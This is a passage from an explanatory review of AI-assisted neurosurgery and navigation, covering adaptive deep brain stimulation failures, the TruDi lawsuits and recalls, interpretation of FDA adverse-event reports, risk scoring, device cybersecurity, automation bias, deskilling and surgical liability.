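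Using one side's signal to control stimulation on both carries a risk because Parkinson's disease often affects one side more than the other. Serrao, Caffi and colleagues note in *Motor outcomes and network effects of adaptive deep brain stimulation programming* that this setup is appropriate only if the two sides' signals are sufficiently linked.

A clean signal can still stop matching the symptoms. Beta power reflects slowness and stiffness better than tremor, and it falls during sleep. In Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026), a patient who had long championed the technology reports that for several weeks his stimulator kept dropping to its lower limit during the day. His speech became more slurred, he froze more often and he fell a few times. He blames a beta signal that was too weak to raise the current. His account cannot rule out other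 causes, such as disease progression, but his explanation fits how the rules work, because under either rule a faded signal lowers the current just as an effective dose of levodopa does.

Badly chosen thresholds are more common. At the first follow-up visit in the Berlin study, the current was stuck at one of its limits in six of the 16 hemispheres. In one patient, the right side stayed at the upper limit for most of the day until the team raised the thresholds from 110 and 270 to 250 and 500. Short recordings in the clinic are a poor guide to the right values, so Busch and colleagues recommend recording for several days at home and initially setting the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of daytime beta power. Even good thresholds can go out of date. In three hemispheres, beta power drifted over several days.

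The loop can also oscillate, because stimulation lowers beta power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that beta power is 1,000 at 1.7 mA and 550 at 2.3 mA, and that the single threshold is 800. The current jumps to 2.3 mA, beta power falls below the threshold, the current drops back, beta power recovers, and the cycle repeats every few seconds. Patients may feel fast changes as tingling. With two thresholds at 600 and 900, the current would hold steady whenever beta power was between them, so it would rise slowly and stop at about 1.83 mA, when beta power reached 900.

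Finally, a lead outside the region with strong beta activity may pick up too little signal, which is another reason to check its position during surgery. Even with a well-placed lead, the contact that works best may not allow recording, as in two of Busch and colleagues' eight patients. The clinician then has to choose between the better contact and the better signal, or control that side using the signal from the other half of the brain. Estimates of how many patients have a usable signal vary widely. Koeglsperger and colleagues cite detection rates of 78–95% in patients off medication, but a study of recordings during surgery found beta activity on both sides in only 47% of 91 patients.

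### Going back to constant stimulation

The limits keep most of these failures from becoming dangerous. In the Berlin patients who stayed on adaptive DBS, the upper and lower limits were on average only 0.58 mA apart. For those who kept the same contact, the lower limit averaged 0.33 mA below their old constant current, so even a stimulator stuck at the lower limit delivered most of the usual dose. A wider range would allow more adaptation but make each mistake larger.

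The other safeguard is to turn adaptation off. Patients in ADAPT-PD could pause it at any time and return to their previous constant settings. UCSF's *Taming Parkinson's Disease with Intelligent Brain Pacemakers* (2024) reports that patients in the trial by Oehrn and colleagues could do the same, or stop stimulation entirely, with a hand-held device. Koeglsperger and colleagues recommend constant DBS as the default whenever there is no reliable signal, but somebody has to notice that the signal has become unreliable. Koeglsperger and colleagues also describe the built-in safeguards of current systems as basic: limits on the current, smoothing, and short pauses after each change.

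The Percept stores beta power as 10-minute averages for up to 60 days. The clinician can later view these averages alongside the current and see how much of each day beta power was above, between or below the thresholds. A current stuck at one limit is obvious on this chart, but an oscillation that repeats every few seconds disappears in a 10-minute average, so the clinician has to look for it in the live signal. Patients can also press a button when symptoms such as freezing appear, which saves a 30-second recording that helps to show what the stimulator was doing at the time.

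Patients have less control over their settings in adaptive mode. The writer in Tomorrow Edition could make small adjustments himself with constant DBS, but needed an appointment for every change in adaptive mode. He switched back to constant stimulation and wants manufacturers to let patients adjust the limits themselves, within some range. Until they do, clinicians should check the saved constant settings at every visit, because the device returns to them when a patient pauses adaptive mode at home.

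## Finding failures and judging reports of harm

A patient who gets worse on adaptive DBS can return to constant stimulation and see whether the symptoms ease. It is much harder to tell whether AI contributed to a surgical injury, because nobody can repeat the operation with the software turned off. One such dispute, over a navigation system called TruDi, has gone to court.

### The TruDi case

Surgeons use TruDi when operating on the sinuses and the base of the skull, close to the eyes, brain and carotid arteries. According to Innolitics' copy of FDA's 2023 clearance summary, a pad generates a magnetic field that induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip. The system calculates the tip's position from that current and shows it on the patient's scan. A tracker on the forehead corrects for head movement.

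TruDi went on sale in 2018. In September 2021, Acclarent (2021), then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced two machine-learning features. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the CT scan, so the system can alert the surgeon when an instrument comes near one. TruPath calculates the shortest path that does not cross bone.

In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* stated that FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury before this change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after it. At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these injuries allegedly happened because TruDi gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. One patient reportedly leaked brain fluid from the nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another's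 skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients sued. The same surgeon had operated on Erin Ralph in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023, each time inflating a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. Ralph's suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Fernihough's suit alleges that Acclarent wanted AI as a marketing tool, rushed it out although the surgeon had warned of unresolved problems, and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations or establish whether the surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, gave that warning. The 80% figure also means little unless we know what the software had to get right.

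Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and the alleged injuries. Integra says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

The courts do not appear to have ruled on causation. Before suing, Ralph asked for permission to question Acclarent under oath and obtain documents. A trial court agreed, but in June Justice Walker directed it to reverse that decision (*In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, 2024). Yeary (2024), a legal commentator openly sympathetic to the company, reports that Ralph had already questioned the surgeon and the firm that monitored her nerves during surgery, with "inconclusive" results. Acclarent had offered a sworn statement naming the AI supplier,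 but Ralph wanted the information from live questioning. The ruling concerned only what she could demand before suing, and she later sued in Dallas.

The latest published development seems to be from February 2026. *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Fort Worth urged the two sides in an AI surgery case to settle a dispute over evidence themselves. The case is probably Fernihough's, which is in the same court.

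### The 2023 recall and four others

In September 2023, Acclarent told hospitals to stop using two models of curette, a scraping instrument, with TruDi until they had installed new software. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) explains that with software version 2.3.1, the screen showed the curette's tip in the wrong place. Possible harms included damage to the patient's sight or the base of the skull. The recall covered 141 units.

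FDA lists the cause as "Software Design Change" and does not mention AI, TruSeg or TruPath. The recall therefore shows that a software change can display the tip in the wrong place, but not that AI did so. Since the fault affected particular curettes, the software probably used the wrong dimensions for them. A bad AI outline would not move the tip on the screen. The faulty change may still have arrived in the same update as a change to the AI, and FDA can revise the stated cause until the recall closes.

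The recall is also unlikely to explain the two strokes, because both operations used balloons and the published accounts do not mention a curette.

Acclarent and Integra have recalled other TruDi parts for similar errors, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0824-2020 Class II Terminated* (2020), *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021), *Z-2507-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2024) and *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025).

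| Recall began | Product | Quantity | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2019 | Suction instruments | 14 | Calibration fault, wrong tip orientation on screen |
| November 2021 | Suction instruments | 1,543 | Wrong calibration, position may be inaccurate |
| September 2023 | Navigation system with curettes | 141 | Software change, wrong tip position on screen |
| July 2024 | Suction instruments | 265 | Wrong calibration, tip position may be wrong |
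| October 2025 | Instrument adapters | 1,198 | Inaccurate with some versions of the patient tracker |

The 2019 recall shows that TruDi could display an instrument wrongly before it had any AI. The largest recall, of suction instruments, began six weeks after the AI launch, and its notice lists damage to the carotid artery as a possible result. If one of those instruments injured a patient in 2022, the report would count towards the post-launch total even if the AI had worked perfectly.

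### What the report counts can establish

Eight reports in about three years is 2.7 a year. At least 100 in about four years is 25 a year, roughly nine times as many. The difference is too large to be chance, but several things besides a less safe device could produce it:

growth in reports = growth in operations × growth in problems per operation × growth in the share of problems reported × growth in reports per problem

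Only the second factor measures whether the device became less safe. If surgeons performed nine times as many operations with TruDi, the reports would rise ninefold with no change in safety. If operations tripled, hospitals became twice as likely to report a problem, and duplicates added a quarter to the count, the reports would multiply by 7.5. Problems per operation would then need to have risen by only about 25% to explain the rest of the increase. But if operations grew by just half and nothing else changed, problems per operation would have risen sixfold. Reuters does not give the number of operations, so both are possible.

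People may have become more likely to report problems. The 2023 recall notice asked hospitals to report any problems to the company, and a lawsuit or news story can prompt people to report older events. FDA also warns that it sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and that reports often lack detail and cannot establish blame by themselves.

The injury counts, one before the launch and at least 10 after it, are even weaker evidence. If the number of operations a year had only doubled, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

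A report's date also does not show which software was running. A hospital may have kept an older version after the launch, or installed the new one without using TruSeg or TruPath. Unless a report gives the version and the features in use, it cannot show whether the AI was involved.

Other databases can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026) lists TruPath among the systems allegedly involved in Ralph's injury, but its only source is the Reuters investigation.

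A ninefold rise is still a good reason to investigate, because an investigation costs little compared with a stroke.

### Evidence that could settle the cause

As Acclarent describes them, neither AI feature calculates the instrument's position, so AI is unlikely to be the direct cause of the most common complaint, a wrong position on the screen. AI could still contribute to harm in other ways. For example, if TruSeg outlined a structure in the wrong place, the alert might come too late, and a surgeon who expects an alert may assume from silence that the instrument is safe.

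Different causes of an injury should leave different traces, so an investigator would need the scan, the registration, the instrument's serial number, the software version, a log of displayed positions and alerts, and a later scan showing the injury.

| Possible cause | What an investigator would expect to find |
| --- | --- |
| Badly calibrated instrument | The same instrument is wrong again on a test bench |
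| Poor registration or a tracker that slipped | Every instrument was displaced in that patient |
| Software error in an instrument's dimensions | All instruments of that model are wrong, but only with some software versions |
| Wrong AI outline | The tip position was right, but the structure's label was misplaced or missing |
| Wrong AI path | The tip position was right, but the suggested path was unsafe |
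| A cause outside the navigation system | Position, outlines and path were all right |

The investigator could then replay the case with the AI features off and see whether the display or the alerts change. That may be impossible for the two stroke cases because, according to Innolitics, TruDi's second version could not archive patient data. The third version can, but FDA cleared it in July 2023, after both operations.

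Even a replay would not prove that the surgeon would have acted differently. To find out whether the AI raised the risk in general, researchers would need the number of operations and injuries with each software version, and some measure of how difficult the operations were. If an artery injury happened once in 2,000 operations (an invented rate), researchers would need about 47,000 operations with each version to reliably detect a doubling of that rate.

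### Recalls and reports for other AI devices

Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale found 182 recalls linked to 60 FDA-authorised AI devices, according to Reuters. Of these recalls, 43% came less than a year after authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

This suggests that some AI devices reach the market with faults that more testing would have found. However, FDA has authorised about half of its AI devices since the end of 2022, so many have not been in use long enough to be recalled late. This alone would make their recalls look early unless the comparison devices were equally new. There were also about three recalls per device, and the TruDi recalls show that repeated recalls of one product can mostly concern accessories.

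Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports to FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's list of 1,357 AI products. At least 115 of the reports (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. That share may be too low, because a surgeon or nurse who sees a wrong result may not know that an algorithm produced it. The list is also incomplete, because FDA compiles it by searching regulatory documents for AI-related terms.

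Reported AI errors can also turn out to have other causes. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one, attributing some of the others to data display or user confusion. Medtronic has an interest in that conclusion and declined to explain every incident fully, but an outsider could not have checked it just by counting the reports.

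Many errors go unreported. A surgeon who notices a bad outline and ignores it has no injury to report, although the same outline might mislead the next surgeon. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that the American Hospital Association asked FDA to adapt its reporting system to problems such as bias and model drift (changes in a model's accuracy over time).

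### Tracing a hazard before use

Reports arrive after the harm, so developers and hospitals also try to predict failures. One common method is failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team goes through each step of a procedure and asks what could go wrong, why, and what would happen next. This example uses invented numbers and a fault like the one in the 2023 recall:

1. A software update changes the stored distance between a curette's sensor and its tip by 3 mm.
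2. The screen shows the tip 3 mm short of where it really is.
3. The surgeon checks the alignment with a separate probe. The update did not affect the probe, so everything looks right.
4. Near the base of the skull, the screen shows 4 mm of clearance. The surgeon advances 2 mm, but the real clearance is only 1 mm.
5. The curette breaks through the bone, and brain fluid leaks into the nose.

Writing out the chain shows that the check in step 3 uses the wrong instrument. If the surgeon touched a known landmark with the curette itself, the error would probably be visible before it caused harm.

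The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and detectability, where 10 is the worst. A detectability score of 10 means the failure is almost impossible to notice in time. Many teams multiply the three scores and start with the failure that has the highest product.

| Failure (invented scores) | Severity | Probability | Detectability | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
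| Curette tip shown 3 mm from its true position | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| Proximity alerts sound too early | 3 | 8 | 6 | 144 |
| System takes several minutes to restart | 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 |
| Another patient's scan on the screen | 10 | 1 | 3 | 30 |

A punctured skull has the same product as a nuisance alarm, and an operation planned on the wrong patient's scan has a lower product than a slow restart. This happens because the scores are ranks rather than measurements, so a severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a 4. If each step on the probability scale stands for a threefold increase in frequency, a failure scored 8 is 729 times as common as one scored 2, but its product is only four times as high if their other scores are equal. The product also depends heavily on judgement. If a colleague gave the curette error 5 instead of 8 for detectability, its product would drop from 144 to 90.

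It is safer to look at severity first and require protection against anything that could kill or disable a patient, even if its product is low. Multiplying makes sense when a team can estimate real probabilities. If the curette error occurs in 1 in 1,000 operations, half of these errors go unnoticed, and one in ten unnoticed errors injures the patient, the risk of injury is 1 in 20,000. If touching a landmark with the curette catches nine out of ten of the errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, the risk falls to 1 in 200,000.

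A team can only score failures it has thought of, so developers also need to test the software on difficult inputs, such as blurred scans, anatomy changed by earlier surgery, or scans with missing slices, to see whether it gives a warning or a confident wrong answer. A former FDA employee told Reuters that the agency's scientists used to try to "break" AI models in this way. About 15 of the 40 people in their unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, but the US health department says it applies the same standards as before and is still recruiting.

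### Software updates and wrong-patient data

An update can introduce a fault into a system that has worked for years. The tests of TruDi's third version compared its positions with those of a very accurate robot and simulated a complete operation. The mean error was 1.2 mm. Such tests cover only the combinations of parts that the developer tries. In the 2025 recall, the problem arose only when certain versions of an adapter and a patient tracker were used together. A system with 20 instruments, three software versions and four tracker versions would have 240 combinations to test.

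When developers update a trained network, they should list every case that became worse as well as the overall score, because the average can hide new errors. Suppose the old version fails on 10 of 200 test scans and the new one fails on eight. If the old version handled six of those eight correctly, surgeons will meet errors they have not learned to expect, even though the total number of failures fell.

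Software can also work correctly on the wrong data. Someone may load a scan from a patient with a similar name, or an old scan of the right patient. The old scan can be harder to notice because, while another person's face will usually fit badly during registration, the patient's own skull will still match a scan taken before an earlier operation, even if that operation removed bone inside the nose.

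In DBS, a mix-up can happen with no visible sign, because a target may reach the operating room as just three coordinates. The team should check the name, date of birth, scan date and side of the brain against the patient, and compare the coordinates with the original plan. Before loading saved settings onto a stimulator, the clinician should also match the implant's serial number to the patient.

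### Cyberattacks on navigation systems and implants

A navigation system is usually an ordinary computer with medical software. TruDi, for example, runs on Windows 10 and can import scans from a disc, a USB stick or the hospital network. Each of these routes could also let in malicious software.

The simplest threat is an attack that makes the system or the scans unavailable. If this happens before surgery, the hospital can postpone the operation. During surgery, the team needs an offline copy of the plan and a way to finish or stop safely without navigation.

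An attack that secretly changes a scan, a plan or an update could be more dangerous, because the system would appear to work normally. Digital signatures let the software detect whether anyone has altered a file since an approved source signed it. They do not reveal errors that were already in the file when it was signed, so the surgeon still has to check landmarks on the patient.

Implants have a wireless link so that clinicians can change their settings without surgery. Someone who gained access to this link could change or stop the stimulation, drain the battery or copy recordings of the patient's brain activity. Encryption and proof of identity reduce this risk, and limits stored inside the implant can block a dangerous current even if the command appears genuine. But security that is too strict can harm patients, since an emergency doctor at another hospital may need to switch the stimulator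 off quickly. One compromise is to make it easy for someone near the patient to switch the stimulator off or return it to safe settings, and to require stronger proof of identity for any other change.

Scoring does not work well for attacks because past failures are a poor guide to how often someone will try, and an attacker can choose a change that the usual checks miss. An attack can also affect many patients at once if their devices get updates from the same server. It is more useful to ask what an attacker could do after getting past one safeguard, and whether a second, independent one would still protect the patient.

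## Designing human oversight that catches errors

For most of the systems described so far, the last safeguard is a person who notices that the output is wrong. That person needs evidence from outside the system, time to use it, attention to spare, the skill to judge the output, and a workable way to stop the system, but few tasks provide all five.

| Task | Independent evidence | Time | Attention | Skill needed | Way to stop |
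| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a DBS target | The visible nucleus, later recordings and test stimulation | Hours or days | Good for one or two targets | Planning by hand | Reject the coordinates |
| Planning many electrode paths | Little, if the angiogram missed a vessel | Hours or days | Falls with each extra path | Reading vessels on scans | Redraw the path |
| Navigation | Landmarks the surgeon can touch | Seconds to minutes | Split between patient and screen | Knowing where the tip should be | Stop using the display |
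| Outlines on live video | Touch, earlier scans, knowledge of anatomy | Seconds | Drawn towards the outline | Recognising anatomy unaided | Turn the outline off |
| A robot's surgical step | The camera view | Often under a second | Fades when nothing goes wrong | Finishing by hand | Stop button, if the tool stops soon enough |
| Adaptive DBS at home | The patient's symptoms | Days or weeks | Nobody watches the signal | Linking symptoms to the stimulator | Return to constant stimulation |

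Human oversight works best during planning, because the surgeon can reject a target before it affects the patient. During live guidance, the surgeon has less time but often more evidence than the software. Cosma and colleagues point out that most AI systems for gallbladder surgery work only from two-dimensional video, while the surgeon can also feel the tissue and knows the patient's history.

Human reviewers may lack the skill to catch an AI program's errors. The trainees in Sonoda and colleagues' gallbladder surgery experiment had five or six years of postgraduate experience and had typically done 64 to 81 of these operations. Without AI, they identified two key areas correctly only 62% and 64% of the time, so someone at that level can't reliably correct a program that marks the same areas.

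Agler's FDA slides from August 2026 list six risks of autonomy:

- An error takes effect before the user can interrupt it.
- The patient comes to harm, for example through uncontrolled bleeding.
- Users distrust or reject the system, and lose its benefit.
- The system fails to adapt to unusual anatomy or changing conditions.
- Clinicians defer to the system over their own judgement even when it is wrong.
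- Users handle the device less and lose track of what it or the patient is doing.

Agler's possible remedies are human factors testing (watching users work with the device), bench tests, animal studies, clinical studies, precision and accuracy tests, and algorithm validation. Of these, only human factors testing and clinical studies are likely to show whether a surgeon notices a mistake.

### How reliance multiplies missed errors

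Suppose an AI system is wrong in 20 of every 1,000 cases and the surgeon catches 80% of its errors. Four errors reach patients. If the surgeon comes to rely on the system and catches only 40%, three times as many errors (12) reach patients even though the software has not changed. Even if the developer then halved the system's error rate, six would reach patients, more than the four missed when the surgeon was alert.

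A catch rate of 40% is plausible. The 19 surgeons in the overlay experiment described earlier caught 39% of the incorrect overlays and rejected 23% of the correct ones. If a system were wrong 2% of the time, surgeons with these rates would reject about eight wrong overlays and 225 correct ones in every 1,000 cases, so only about one rejection in 30 would be justified. Surgeons therefore need to be better at telling good output from bad, and making them more suspicious in general would not help much.

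### Why two checks on the same scan are not independent

If two people each catch 80% of errors independently, they both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so adding a second checker would reduce the rate of undetected errors from 0.4% to 0.08%.

But if 15% of the errors come from a faulty scan, such as one distorted by a metal implant, and both people judge the plan on that scan, neither can see those errors. To catch 80% of all errors, each person must then catch about 94% of the rest. Together they catch nearly all of the rest but none of the 15%, so about 0.31% of cases still go ahead with an error. The second check removes less than a quarter of the errors that the first missed, whereas an independent check would remove four fifths.

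A second program that reads the same scan is a limited check, and so is a colleague who knows that someone else has already approved the plan. A microelectrode recording or a landmark on the patient's skull is more useful because it can be right when the scan is wrong.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting good advice

There is little surgical evidence on automation bias. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* reports that AI changed the annotations on gallbladder images in 27% of cases, and that 70% of these changes were safer. The other changes, in about 8% of all cases, were not safer.

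*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a test in which surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery cases. After seeing expert answers, the surgeons changed 7.6% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% from unfavourable to favourable, so they had been too generous about three times as often as too harsh.

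Studies of image reading measure the effect more directly. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. The AI improved their results overall, but wrong advice led them to abandon initially correct estimates at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that other research on time pressure is mixed. It also cites a meta-analysis, covering tasks such as reading heart traces and giving drugs, in which wrong computer advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

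In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-ray examinations before and after seeing an AI's answer and a heat map. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. Based on the overall figures, the feedback would raise average accuracy unless the AI was wrong in nearly three quarters of cases. But average accuracy gives every error equal weight, and in surgery the harm from one cut artery can outweigh many small improvements.

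Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reviews a mammography experiment with 27 radiologists, whose accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

Some of this research probably exaggerates automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and no sign of it in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks close to their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent.

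These results apply best to planning, where a surgeon also sits at a screen and judges an image. They apply less well to live surgery, where the surgeon can also use touch and the patient's responses as evidence. Surgeons have far more reason to be careful during an operation, but they also have less time and other tasks to do.

There is less research on unjustified distrust. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76% on diagnostic cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access missed most of the possible benefit, perhaps because they dismissed good answers or asked poor questions.

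### Losing track of the operation

An overlay can help a surgeon with the task and still make them miss something else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews four experiments on this. The overlays came from scans rather than AI, but an AI outline probably competes for attention in much the same way.

In the first study, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through the nose of a model head. The head contained a stray screw and an abnormally positioned optic nerve. With the ordinary view, 12 of the 17 participants noticed at least one of these problems. When outlines of the arteries and nerves were laid over the picture, only one of 15 did, although this group steered more accurately.

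In a second experiment, 15 of 25 people who had the guidance on a separate monitor noticed the screw, compared with eight of 25 who had it overlaid on the main picture. This supports the London pituitary team's decision to keep its outlines on a second screen, although almost nobody in either group noticed the nerve.

The third experiment suggests that any kind of guidance can distract users. Nine of ten students and junior doctors noticed a stray surgical clip when they worked unaided. Four of ten noticed it with scans on a separate screen, and two to four of ten did with each of the three kinds of overlay.

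The fourth study found that an overlay had no effect. Its 73 surgeons and trainees only watched a video, and about a quarter noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, with or without the overlay. Counting instrument movements had a much larger effect. Three of the 39 people who counted noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who did not count. The extra work of using guidance may therefore do more harm than the overlay itself. Hults and colleagues warn that the groups were small and that a person who spots one odd object starts looking for others.

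Robotic surgery physically separates the surgeon from the patient and the bedside team. According to *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, surgeons at a console can't see the table and the team clearly, and robot arms often collide with each other, the assistant or the patient. The bedside team can warn the surgeon, but it may lose concentration because the robot leaves it with less to do.

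### Whether skills fade

The best-known warning comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on live video. Sánchez cites a study that compared doctors' unassisted examinations before and after their clinics began using AI routinely. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. The study had no control group, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

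*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) studied the same question prospectively in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
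| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. But the experienced doctors' result is compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in the earlier study. They had used AI for only 100 to 312 colonoscopies each, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer in the last phase. This trial could easily have missed a slow loss of skill over several years.

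AI may also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors (*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*). Ninomiya, Matsunobu and colleagues report that medical students learned landmarks about as well from AI navigation as from surgeons (*Educational Impact of Artificial Intelligence‐Navigation Surgery on Anatomical Landmark Recognition*).

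Colonoscopy is a fair model for outlines on live video because both involve spotting things on a moving picture. It is a weaker model for DBS planning, which surgeons do far less often. A surgeon who stops planning by hand may get little other practice.

### Planning first and showing uncertainty

One remedy is for the surgeon to choose a target before seeing the AI's. This preserves an independent opinion and records every disagreement. The AI can still mislead people, since readers in both the pathology and the X-ray experiments gave their own answers first and some still abandoned correct ones. Neither experiment shows how much worse the readers would have done if they had seen the AI's answer first.

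The surgeon also needs a rule for disagreements with the AI. When their targets differ, it is better to find out why, for example by looking at a second type of scan, than to give in to the temptation to use the midpoint, though on live video there is no time to investigate. If the surgeon's target is right and the AI's is 3 mm off, the midpoint is 1.5 mm off, and nobody chose it on anatomical grounds.

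Another remedy is to show how uncertain the system is. *Using Registration Uncertainty Visualization in a User Study* (Simpson, Ma and colleagues, 2006) found that people needed fewer attempts to locate a target and failed less often when they could see the uncertainty. *Visualization of Tracking Uncertainty in AR-based Surgical Guidance* (Acherki, Nigay and colleagues, 2026) tested four displays on a drilling task with 24 non-professionals and then four surgeons. Accuracy improved by 24%, but the task took 76% longer. In *Optimizing registration uncertainty visualization to support intraoperative decision-making during brain tumor resection* (Geshvadi, Dorent and colleagues), surgeons in a simulated tumour operation preferred to see the uncertainty as a number in millimetres close to the probe.

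Acherki and colleagues also found that the displays raised users' trust, which is good only if the displayed uncertainty is correct. *Are Registration Uncertainty and Error Monotonically Associated* (2019) describes a colour map that surgeons could use to disregard badly aligned regions. The map works only if regions with larger error also have higher uncertainty. In the ultrasound study described earlier, the correlation between error and uncertainty was just 0.20.

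A program can also measure the wrong kind of uncertainty. *On the Ambiguity of Registration Uncertainty* (Luo, Frisken and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes uncertainty about how far a point has moved from uncertainty about what tissue is there. The surgeon usually needs to know about the tissue. In the middle of a large tumour, a point's position may be uncertain by 4 mm even though the tissue there is certain to be tumour, while at the tumour's edge, 1 mm of uncertainty can leave the tissue type completely open.

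A system can also withhold its output when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the overall harm from automation bias but led to more missed findings, perhaps because people take the absence of output to mean that nothing is wrong.

### Landmark checks and alarms

Landmark checks test the guidance against the patient's anatomy. *Comprehensive review on endonasal endoscopic sinus surgery* reports a typical navigation error of about 2 mm in clinical use and calls for accuracy checks at the start of the operation and again during it. If the check is compulsory before each risky step, it happens even when the surgeon doesn't suspect an error. However, it covers only what the surgeon touches, so it can miss brain shift or a fault in another instrument. People may also rush a check that has passed many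 times before.

Surgeons don't have to attend to an alarm until it sounds. The sinus review describes systems that use light and sound to warn the surgeon as an instrument approaches a marked structure. But an alarm relies on the same tracking and outline as the display, so it is not an independent check. With a 2 mm error in either, an alarm set for 3 mm could sound when the instrument is actually 5 mm from the structure, or not until it is 1 mm away.

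When danger is rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose one approach in 100 is dangerous, and the alarm sounds for 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. In 1,000 approaches it sounds about 59 times, and only nine of those alarms are real. A surgeon who has heard 50 false alarms will probably react more slowly to the next real one. Surgeons may also fail to act because no alert came, which *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* counts as a form of automation bias.

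### Staged autonomy and practice without assistance

In staged autonomy, a robot needs approval before each step, or gets more autonomy only after performing well with less. The surgeon then decides while the robot is stationary, so stopping distance matters less. In the rabbit experiment, for example, the surgeon started each phase because the network could not reliably choose the phase.

The evidence for staging is otherwise indirect, and beginning with easy cases may teach surgeons to trust the robot just before the hard cases arrive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later. Approval can also become a reflex after 16 approvals in a row. Training should therefore include some simulated cases in which the surgeon should refuse.

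General training in AI does not seem to be enough to help doctors catch a model's errors. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy. Practice on a specific system's known errors seems more promising, though this is a judgement rather than a finding.

Surgeons can work on their skill directly by practising regularly without assistance. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* says the critical test of training is whether performance persists once the guidance is gone. However, switching AI off to practise on patients could mean missed polyps, since the inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 31.9% before AI was introduced. Surgeons can avoid this risk by practising on recorded cases and simulators, or by planning a case by hand before they open the AI's version.

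### Who is responsible

In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper for a US surgical society, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) start from the usual legal test of what a reasonably competent surgeon would have done. A surgeon who follows bad advice can be negligent if a careful colleague would have recognised it as bad. Courts have rarely let doctors blame a tool, and have held them liable for relying on faulty diagnostic software.

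Doctors can also be blamed for rejecting an AI's advice. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a public survey about cases in which an AI recommended departing from standard care. When the patient did badly, respondents blamed doctors who kept to standard care no less than those who followed the AI.

Surgeons mostly accept that they have final responsibility. The argument against holding only them responsible is that other people create many of the errors. A developer may be liable for a defective design, poor testing or a missing warning, and a hospital for buying an unsuitable system or failing to install updates. Contracts can shift the cost between them. There is little case law on surgical AI, and a 2026 JMIR news feature calls the question of liability unresolved.

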